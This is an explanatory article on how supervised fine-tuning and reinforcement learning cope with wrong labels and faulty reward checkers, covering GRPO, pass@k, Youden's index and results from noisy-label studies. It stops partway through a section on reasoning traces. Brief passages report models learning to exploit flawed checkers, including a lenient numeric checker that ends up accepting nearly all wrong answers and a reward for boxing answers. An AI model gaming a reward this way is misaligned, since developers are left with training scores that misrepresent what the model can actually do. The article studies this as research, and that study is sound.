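# Tolerance of noisy training signals in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and what it shows about memorisation and generalisation

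## How the two methods use their training signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways of training a language model after pretraining, the long first stage on general text. In SFT, developers supply questions with answers, and training makes those answers more likely. In RL, developers supply questions and a way of scoring answers. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often combine the two methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three kinds of training after pretraining: SFT for format and basic instruction following, RL on human preferences, and RL on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

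Both kinds of training signal can be wrong, because people write faulty example answers, answer keys contain mistakes, and scoring programs give good answers the wrong score. Several studies have found that RL still improves a model when a large share of the scores used in training are wrong, and some researchers connect this to a broader idea about what each method teaches. Judging those findings requires knowing what each method does with a single answer.

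### Imitating a given answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In this section, x is the question, y is an answer, θ is the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and π(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Fine-tuning changes θ, which changes these probabilities. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question sum to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others.

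SFT minimises a loss, a number that measures how improbable the model finds the given answer:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the reference answer, and the model sees the question and all the reference tokens before it. The loss is zero when every reference token has probability 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Training takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss:

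−∇L(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises a quantity fastest. Each term therefore makes one reference token more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the RL method GRPO described below, writes SFT and RL in the same form, as a direction multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so the update doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

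### Scoring the model's own answers

RL maximises the average reward of the answers that the model itself samples. In this setting researchers call the model the policy, and each sampled answer a rollout. If r(x, y) is the reward, the objective for one question and its gradient are:

J(θ) = Σ over all y of π(y | x) r(x, y)

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π

The second line, called the policy gradient, follows from the first because ∇π equals π ∇ log π, which turns a sum over all possible answers into an average (written E) over sampled ones. Like SFT, it uses the direction that makes a text more probable, but the model generates the text and the reward multiplies that direction. The reward needs no gradient, so the scorer can be any program or a person.

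With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula above gives wrong answers zero weight, so it never directly lowers their probability. Practical methods instead weight each answer by its advantage, r − b, where b is a baseline, typically an average reward. Answers that score above the baseline become more probable, and those below it become less probable. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is because the total probability is fixed at 1, which makes the average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers zero. Such a baseline only reduces how much the gradient varies between batches of rollouts.

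GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, takes its baseline from a group of rollouts to the same question. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token in the rollout gets that same value. A group in which all rewards are equal gives no gradient at all. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups that are nearly unanimous. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone right answer has an advantage of about 7.9, against 0.98 without the division. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out for this reason, though a lone success on a hard question may be just what a model should learn from.

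Sampling takes a lot of compute, so training often takes several steps on one batch of rollouts, and the policy drifts away from the version that produced them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) limits this drift by clipping the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability at sampling time. With the paper's setting of 0.2, a good action stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2, and a bad one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. An action whose probability has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82 and training with no limit on this drift averaged −0.39. GRPO also uses clipping.

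The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before RL began. GRPO subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the objective, so moving away from the reference model improves the objective only if the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common in RL for reasoning, where many implementations switch it off.

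### Where rewards come from

For mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer key and a checker, which extracts the final answer from the rollout, standardises its form and compares it with the key. For programming, the computer runs the rollout against unit tests, which are small cases with known correct outputs. Researchers call both arrangements reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3. The paper uses "verifier" for whatever decides the reward, including language models that compare a rollout with a reference answer.

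When there is no answer key or test, as with a request for advice, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. It usually learns from human judgments about which of two answers is better. These sources of reward can overlap. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to mathematics with a learned reward model whose training data came from checking answers by rule.

All three sources of the training signal produce errors. A crude checker rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", an incomplete set of unit tests passes a faulty program, and a reward model can score poor answers highly. Some of these errors are random, and others recur whenever an answer has a certain property.

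### One question, four rollouts

Suppose the question is 17 × 6, and a toy model has six possible replies:

- A: 60 + 42 = 102, the most common reply, and right
- B: 60 + 52 = 112, wrong
- C: 96 with no working, wrong
- D: 120 − 18 = 102, right
- E: adding 17 six times to reach 102, right but rare
- F: everything else, all of it wrong

Training samples four rollouts, A, B, C and D, and the checker returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation gets ±0.87, with the same signs.) Now suppose a developer instead applies SFT to the original model, with E as the only reference answer. The table gives the probabilities after one update of each kind, for a model with one adjustable score per reply. Both updates use a step size of 1, with no clipping or KL penalty.

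| Reply | Before | After the RL step | After the SFT step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| B (wrong) | 25% | 19.0% | 23.2% |
| C (wrong) | 15% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| D (right) | 10% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| E (right, the reference) | 2% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| F (wrong) | 18% | 17.6% | 17.9% |
| All right replies | 42% | 52.1% | 43.6% |

The RL step raises the probabilities of the two sampled right answers, A and D, and lowers those of the two sampled wrong ones, B and C. E's probability barely changes because the model did not sample it. If a second step reused the same four rollouts, clipping at 0.2 would block the update, because the probabilities of A and D have already risen by a quarter and those of B and C have fallen by about as much.

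The SFT step triples the probability of E. It changes the probabilities of the other replies without regard to whether they are correct. A loses the most because it was the most probable, and C gains slightly even though it is wrong. If SFT continued on this one example, E would approach 100% and D would disappear along with the errors. A real model is less extreme, since its answers share parameters and training on one worked multiplication may help with others. If E had contained a mistake, the SFT step would have produced exactly the same six probabilities, but the total for right replies would have fallen from 40% to about 37%.

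One can also describe SFT as an unusual kind of RL. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient in which only an exact match with the reference earns a reward, weighted by 1 divided by the reference's probability. For E, which has a probability of 2%, the weight is 50. The paper attributes SFT's weaker generalisation to this weight, which becomes huge when the model gives the reference a low probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the weight cancels in expectation, so it does not make the SFT gradient blow up. In our example, the model would sample E only 2% of the time, and 2% of 50 is 1. The all-or-nothing reward is the more secure part of the comparison. SFT on E gives no reward to A or D, although both are correct.

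### Measuring the result

Most studies measure success by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is then ordinary accuracy on a single try. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing n answers to each question, counting the c that were right, and averaging

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

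over the questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the four rollouts above, two of them right, the estimate of pass@1 is 0.5 and that of pass@2 is 0.83, because only one of the six possible pairs contains no right answer. Their programming model solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

A gap of that size means a model can often produce a right answer that it does not usually give. RL can raise pass@1 by making such answers more frequent, without adding new ones. *DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern in its own model on two mathematics benchmarks, where RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote among the samples but left pass@k unchanged.

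Researchers also distinguish in-distribution tests, whose questions resemble the training questions, from out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which differ in rule, format or subject. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10; in the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the rule each time. With a hand of 4, 5, 7 and king, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule the same calculation gives 30, so the model has to find another, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4).

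### The two claims

*DeepSeekMath* had already raised the problem of unreliable rewards in 2024. It observed that algorithms at the time relied completely on the reward, and that about 20% of the labels were wrong even in PRM800K, which trained annotators had labelled carefully.

The first claim is that RL tolerates a bad training signal better than SFT does. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) supports this claim. With 40% of the rewards flipped in mathematics training, Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) used SFT to train a small model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The model's pass@2 fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as more of the solutions were corrupted. Further training with GRPO, an RL method, raised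 it to about 60% at every level of corruption. Because GRPO ran on the original, uncorrupted dataset, this is evidence that RL can repair a model after bad SFT, but not that RL can learn from bad rewards.

The second claim is a proposed explanation of the first: RL tolerates errors because it generalises by learning rules that carry over to new cases, whereas SFT memorises its examples, including the mistakes. The contrast comes from Chu and colleagues, who use "memorisation" to mean near-exact reproduction of training examples. Later work, such as *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this contrast. Chu and colleagues tested performance under changed rules and changed images, not after training on wrong answers or wrong rewards, so the first claim could be true even if this explanation is false.

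## What counts as noise, and when two noise levels are comparable

Studies of noisy training usually report the noise as a percentage, but they count different things. Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards, whereas Misra and colleagues corrupted a share of the worked solutions used for SFT. Flipped rewards and corrupted solutions affect training differently, and so do different kinds of wrong reward.

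### Kinds of bad signal

In SFT, the error is in the example answer. For the question 17 × 6, a wrong example answer might read "60 + 52 = 112", and training makes every token of it more probable, including the correct "60".

Zhu and Kang (2026) point out in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that reward errors in RL can come from the answer key or from the checker. If the correct answer is 102 but the key lists 112, even a perfect checker rewards 112 and rejects 102. A crude checker may reject "102.0" even when the key is right.

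Both of these mistakes recur whenever the same answer comes up, which makes them systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on the question and the answer themselves. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic ones can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the error. In one experiment the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers.

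Experimenters produce random errors by flipping rewards at random. They can flip each rollout's reward independently, or flip all the rewards for a question together, so that every right answer gets 0 and every wrong one gets 1. With the earlier rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, flipping the whole group reverses the sign of each advantage but doesn't change its size. Flipping only the second reward gives 1, 1, 0 and 1, which changes all four advantages, to +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. The difference between the two methods is larger when all the answers are wrong. Flipping a whole group of eight wrong answers gives eight equal rewards, so there is still no gradient. If each reward has a separate 10% chance of flipping, at least one wrong answer is rewarded in 57% of such groups, and a lone rewarded answer gets an advantage of 2.65.

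Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared these schemes on short Python problems. At 10% noise, an 8-billion-parameter model's final average score was 0.883 under whole-group flips and 0.863 under separate flips, against 0.884 without noise. The figure for separate flips comes from only two runs. Their experiment also redrew the noise each time a question came up, so an error on one pass could disappear on the next, whereas a wrong answer key stays wrong on every pass. Zhu and Kang object to random flips because the usual checkers are fixed rules that always give the same answer the same reward.

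A vague reward is coarse or only weakly related to the goal, but not reversed. A single right-or-wrong score for a long solution is coarse because it doesn't show which step failed, though the score itself may be correct. A reward for putting the final answer in a box is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct.

What counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi note, but it is not an error if only the final answer matters.

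### Youden's index

A useful measure of a checker's errors is J, or Youden's index, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, take from a 1950 paper by Youden:

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right answers that the checker rewards. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of right answers that it rejects. J is TPR minus FPR, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it equals the average reward of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for an uninformative one, and negative when the checker rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. Rad and colleagues find that, for random errors, the sign of J determines whether RL improves the model or makes it worse.

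Flipping 40% of rewards at random makes the false positive and false negative rates both 0.4, so J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The two rates can also differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, which gives a J of 0.7.

J is different from the share of rewards that are correct. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions correctly and the checker rejects everything. Then 95% of the rewards are correct, but J is 0, because right and wrong answers get the same reward.

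J can also change during training. Suppose a checker rewards any boxed answer, and the model boxes 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. J is then 0.2, the same as with 40% random flips. Random flips would keep J at 0.2 throughout training, but here the model can learn to box every answer, which raises both rates to 100% and lowers J to 0.

A single J for a whole dataset can also hide differences between questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that passed some faulty programs. On average the tests separated correct programs from faulty ones, so J was above zero, but the rewards for programs with real bugs were concentrated on particular tasks.

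### One wrong key

Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question. The model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the key's wrong answer 5% of the time, and other wrong answers 65% of the time.

| Model's answer | Share of rollouts | Reward given | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| The wrong answer in the key | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Any other wrong answer | 65% | 0 | 0 |

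The label is wholly wrong, yet 65% of the rewards are correct. The checker rewards none of the right answers, so TPR is 0. Wrong answers make up 70% of rollouts, and the checker rewards 5 in 70 of them, so FPR is about 0.07 and J is about −0.07. This is slightly worse than an uninformative reward (J = 0) but far from a fully reversed one (J = −1).

In a group of eight rollouts, there is a 66% chance that none matches the key. All the rewards are then 0 and GRPO gets no gradient. When exactly one rollout matches, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, whether or not their answers are actually correct.

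If the answer key is wrong and the model never produces the key's answer, all responses in a group get the same reward, so GRPO spends computation on the question but learns nothing from it. SFT still trains on the wrong answer. In the toy model of the previous section, SFT pushes hardest toward the reference answer when that answer starts out improbable.

### What "40% noise" means

The table applies this to a whole dataset, assuming the model gives right and wrong answers in the proportions above on every question. In the row for unreachable keys, the model never gives the answer that the wrong key lists, and 70% of its answers are wrong in other ways.

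| Form of 40% noise | Wrong rewards | J over all questions | J on affected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong demonstrations in SFT | none, as SFT has no rewards | undefined | undefined |
| Wrong keys, reachable | 14% | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| Wrong keys, unreachable | 12% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Random flips per rollout | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 (all questions) |
| Flips of whole questions | 40% | 0.20 | −1 |

In SFT, 40% of the examples push the model towards a wrong answer, but in RL, wrong keys at the same rate make only 12% or 14% of the rewards wrong. Going by J alone, reachable wrong keys at a 40% rate are about as bad as random flips at 21%, although only the wrong keys repeat their errors. So a study that corrupts 40% of labels for both methods doesn't give them equally bad training signals. Such a comparison still helps someone with a flawed dataset choose a method, but it is weaker evidence about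 which method copes better with a given amount of misleading signal.

The stated noise percentage may be wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from an earlier study and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because those answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar error with programs that pass a task's original tests but fail a longer set. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

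### Wrong labels within and beyond the model's reach

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested whether it matters if the model can produce the answer given by a wrong label. They call a wrong label active if the model gives it a probability above zero, and inactive if that probability is exactly zero. By this definition almost no label is inactive, since a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. In practice, the distinction is whether the answer appears among the rollouts.

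They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with strings the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced correct labels during training with wrong answers the model itself had generated. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three out-of-distribution tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the out-of-distribution tests.

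| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | OOD, inactive | OOD, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every noise level. With 90% inactive labels, the model gained more than 11 points in mathematics even though only 80 problems still had a usable key, whereas with 90% active labels it finished below its starting score. At intermediate noise levels, the mathematics scores are close, and Yang and colleagues give no error bars, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. The gap between active and inactive labels is wider on out-of-distribution tests and mostly grows with the noise. At 50% noise, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored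 46.8 in mathematics with inactive labels and 40.5 with active ones, and a Llama-based model scored 44.2 and 38.1 respectively.

The active condition is harsher than an ordinary mistake in a key because the wrong label changes with the model. A fixed wrong answer may become rare as the model improves, but it doesn't always. When Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong keys taken from a model's own errors, the model earned 149% more reward on them during training than on correct keys. In their work, using random whole numbers as keys also lowered a model's accuracy below its starting level, so an answer that the model seldom gives can still do damage.

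Wrong labels did not stop the model from improving on the very questions they belonged to. Early in training, Yang and colleagues found, its accuracy rose about equally on questions with right and wrong labels. They attribute this to shared parameters: learning to solve one problem helps with others. Their analysis gives a critical share of active wrong labels, below which right answers gain on the wrong labels early in training:

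ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and γ measures how much a training step on correctly labelled questions helps with wrongly labelled ones. If the advantages are equal in size, the critical share is 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5. The result assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. Since γ depends on how much the questions have in common, the limit varies between datasets.

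Yang and colleagues used the early improvement to repair labels. After five passes through the data, their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been gaining share and was also the most common in earlier passes. At 50% noise, this raised the mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive labels and from 35.5 to 41.9 with active ones.

### Wrong labels with mostly right rewards

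Test-time reinforcement learning, the method in *TTRL* (2025), trains without an answer key. It samples 64 answers to each question, takes the most common one as the label, and rewards answers that match it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

The explanation is the same as for the wrong key. When the label is wrong, a wrong answer still correctly gets 0 as long as it differs from the label. The paper calls this a "Lucky Hit". Most wrong answers did differ from the label, because the model's answers were widely scattered and the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of the total. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which also rewards agreement with a majority vote, reports the same pattern on this competition, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct.

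The 92% overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time and its most common answer, which is wrong, 17% of the time. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, but J is about −0.18 because only a wrong answer is rewarded. On the 37% of questions with a right label, J is 1. The useful signal therefore comes from those questions, and the many correct zeros elsewhere add little. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that the method raised the model's accuracy on this test from 12.9% to 40.2%.

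*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong majority labels. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour a different answer. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error, and it makes a wrong label more likely when the most probable answer is wrong.

### Four meanings of "robust"

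Researchers also use "robust" for different results. It can mean that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, or that it does so just as fast. Rad and colleagues argue for only the first, when errors are random and J is positive, and they sum it up as "rate, not fate". In their analysis, noise slows learning, so in a run of fixed length a delay can look like a permanent loss.

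"Robust" often means only that accuracy falls little for each unit of noise. Lv and colleagues' model lost about 4 points at 40% noise, while Zhu and Kang's lost 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 at 100%. Both models lost roughly one point per 10% of noise, yet Lv and colleagues present RL as robust and Zhu and Kang call noise "destructive". Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys, so the similar rates of loss don't show equal tolerance.

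How much performance drops also depends on the metric. With 40% of groups flipped, Plesner and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 0.756, compared with 0.814 without noise, but pass@16 did not fall.

The weakest meaning of noise tolerance is that training doesn't collapse. Egashira and colleagues distinguish collapse, where true performance falls during training, from a plateau, where it rises but levels off too low. Yang and colleagues' model avoided collapse with 70% active labels. Its mathematics score rose from 24.8 to 35.0, but that was only about half the gain it made with 10% inactive labels.

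## What wrong examples do to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate wrong examples just as it does right ones. But the model trains on thousands of examples, and if the wrong ones are wrong in different ways, the correct ones can outweigh them.

### The best fit to noisy labels

Suppose a question has five possible answers and appears many times in the training data. The label is right in 60% of cases, and the other 40% of labels fall evenly on the four wrong answers, 10% each. If qₖ is the share of labels that give answer k, and πₖ is the model's probability for that answer, the average SFT loss is

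−Σₖ qₖ log πₖ = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q), the entropy of the labels, doesn't depend on the model. The second term, the KL divergence, is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise. The best fit therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the labels, which is 60% for the right answer and 10% for each wrong one. A model that always gave its most probable answer would then be right every time despite the 40% noise, so SFT can average out errors too.

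With K possible answers and a noise share α that falls evenly on the wrong ones, the right answer gets 1 − α and each wrong answer gets α/(K − 1). The right answer stays in front as long as

α < (K − 1)/K

For five answers the limit is 80%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that below this limit, a network that estimates the label shares correctly approaches the best achievable accuracy as its training data grows without bound. In the paper's experiments on two image datasets, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise neared the limit. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) had already come close to the limit for ten answers. It trained a network on 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and the network still recognised digits with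 over 90% accuracy. If random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, the right label has a share of 10.9% and each wrong label has 9.9%. The network needed a much larger dataset to learn from such a small difference.

The limit drops when the wrong labels tend to give the same answer. If they all do, that answer becomes more common than the right one once the noise passes 50%, no matter how many other answers are possible. At 55% noise, for example, the right answer gets 45% of the labels. Four wrong answers would get about 14% each if the errors were spread evenly among them, but a single wrong answer gets the full 55%.

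Most SFT datasets include each question only once, with one reference answer, so any averaging has to happen across similar questions, through the parameters they share. Free-form answers help because there are so many ways to be wrong that scattered errors rarely coincide, although common mistakes do.

### Sampling from the fitted model

When 40% of the training labels are wrong, a model that matches the label proportions exactly also gives a wrong answer 40% of the time under ordinary sampling. It has learned both which answer is best and how often its sources were wrong. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model that perfectly matches an even mixture of sources cannot outperform the best of them on average.

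Lowering the sampling temperature removes this restriction. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability rises from 60% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among its sources.

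Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on games by players rated below a cap. At a temperature near zero, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a level of around 1500. A model with a cap of 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on, which the paper links to less diversity in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the vote works only if the sources' errors are uncorrelated. If most players made the same blunder in a position, the vote would select that blunder.

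### Fitting individual wrong labels

The averaging argument describes a model that fits the overall proportions of the labels, but a large network can also fit every label separately. If each question appears with a single label, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1, even if the label is wrong.

How easily networks fit wrong labels was a surprise in 2016. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR10, a dataset with ten categories, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). A standard image network reached 100% accuracy on these labels and about 10% on new images, the same as chance. Training took only modestly longer than with true labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and the error on new images rose steadily with the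 share of random labels.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised the exceptions. If patterns come first, a developer can limit the damage from wrong labels by stopping training early. Some training techniques also hindered the memorising of noise without hurting performance on real data. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

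Small language models can show the same order. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums. The training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. They scored the first digit of each answer. By about step 4,000, the model got this digit right for nearly all of the wrongly labelled additions, although it had never seen their correct sums. After step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong labels. By the end it reproduced almost all of them and still answered new additions almost perfectly. In Yang and colleagues' RL runs, accuracy on wrongly labelled questions also rose early in training.

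Du and colleagues also read out the predictions of the intermediate layers. Just before the final layer, the correct digit was still the top prediction for about half of the wrongly labelled additions. The final layer then replaced it with the memorised digit, so the network was still doing the calculation before applying what it had memorised. The noise rate was low, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to fail eventually as noise increases.

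Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 after 112. Early in training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, and a small image network did the same. This result may not carry over to language-model fine-tuning, which uses small batches, because each of their training steps used the whole dataset. Their other finding agrees with the earlier addition experiment. With 80% wrong labels, a network's own answers were poor, but filtering its weights to keep only each neuron's dominant frequency recovered near-perfect accuracy on new sums. The network had learned the rule, although its memorised errors hid this, so memorising wrong labels does not prove that a model has failed to generalise.

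### Accuracy lost in pretrained language models

*ROBUSTFT* (Luo, Luo et al., 2024) measured the damage by fine-tuning three pretrained models on five question sets, with wrong answers in 30%, 50% or 70% of the training examples. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question set | Before SFT | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.3 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
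| ARC (science questions) | 82.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| Drop (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| FPB (financial text) | 75.5 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline 8.9% loss on MMLU at 30% noise is a relative figure, equal to a drop of 5.8 points from 65.3. The paper measures losses against the model before fine-tuning, not against a model fine-tuned on clean data, so they mix the effect of noise with any effect of the fine-tuning itself. On FPB, fine-tuning with 30% wrong answers still raised accuracy.

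Larger models were not more robust to noise. On MMLU with 30% noise, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 stayed at 55%, while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. At 70% noise, all three models scored between 37% and 41%, so the model with the highest initial score had lost the most.

These losses are larger than we would expect from the averaging argument. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three options in each MMLU question, the right answer would still be the most common label at 70% noise, with 30% against about 23% for each wrong option, and an ideal fit would still pick it. Actual fine-tuning, with limited data and a model that can fit single examples, falls well short of that ideal.

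*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning on noisy and clean data for three tasks, using GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Some of the noise was wrong outputs: the opposite sentiment label, an answer taken from another question, or an unrelated French sentence as the translation. The rest was typing or grammar errors in the input text. The paper measured accuracy for sentiment, F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

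| Task and model | Clean SFT | 20% wrong outputs | 30% wrong outputs | 40% wrong outputs | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 70.6 |
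| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |

Grammar errors in the input hardly mattered, and typing errors changed most scores by no more than about two points. Wrong outputs caused nearly all of the drop in scores. Sampling cannot explain this drop, because the models always produced their most probable token. The wrong examples had changed which tokens were most probable.

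The sentiment and translation results fit the theory. Flipping a sentiment label always produces the same wrong answer, so the limit is 50%, and Qwen2's accuracy fell steeply as the noise approached it. The wrong translations had little in common with each other, and Qwen2 and Llama-2 lost only about two points. The question-answering results fit less well, because Qwen2 lost 18 points even though the wrong answers were also scattered.

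Chance also has a large effect at these noise levels. Three more runs of Llama-2 on sentiment with 40% of labels flipped, which differed only in random seed, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The first was unharmed, while the last did worse than guessing. A single run near the limit is therefore weak evidence, and chance may explain why Llama-2 scored higher on questions at 40% noise than at 30%.

### Reasoning traces with wrong content

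In the experiments described so far, each target was a short answer, and noise replaced all of it. Developers also use SFT to teach reasoning, with targets called reasoning traces that contain pages of working. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of correct steps.

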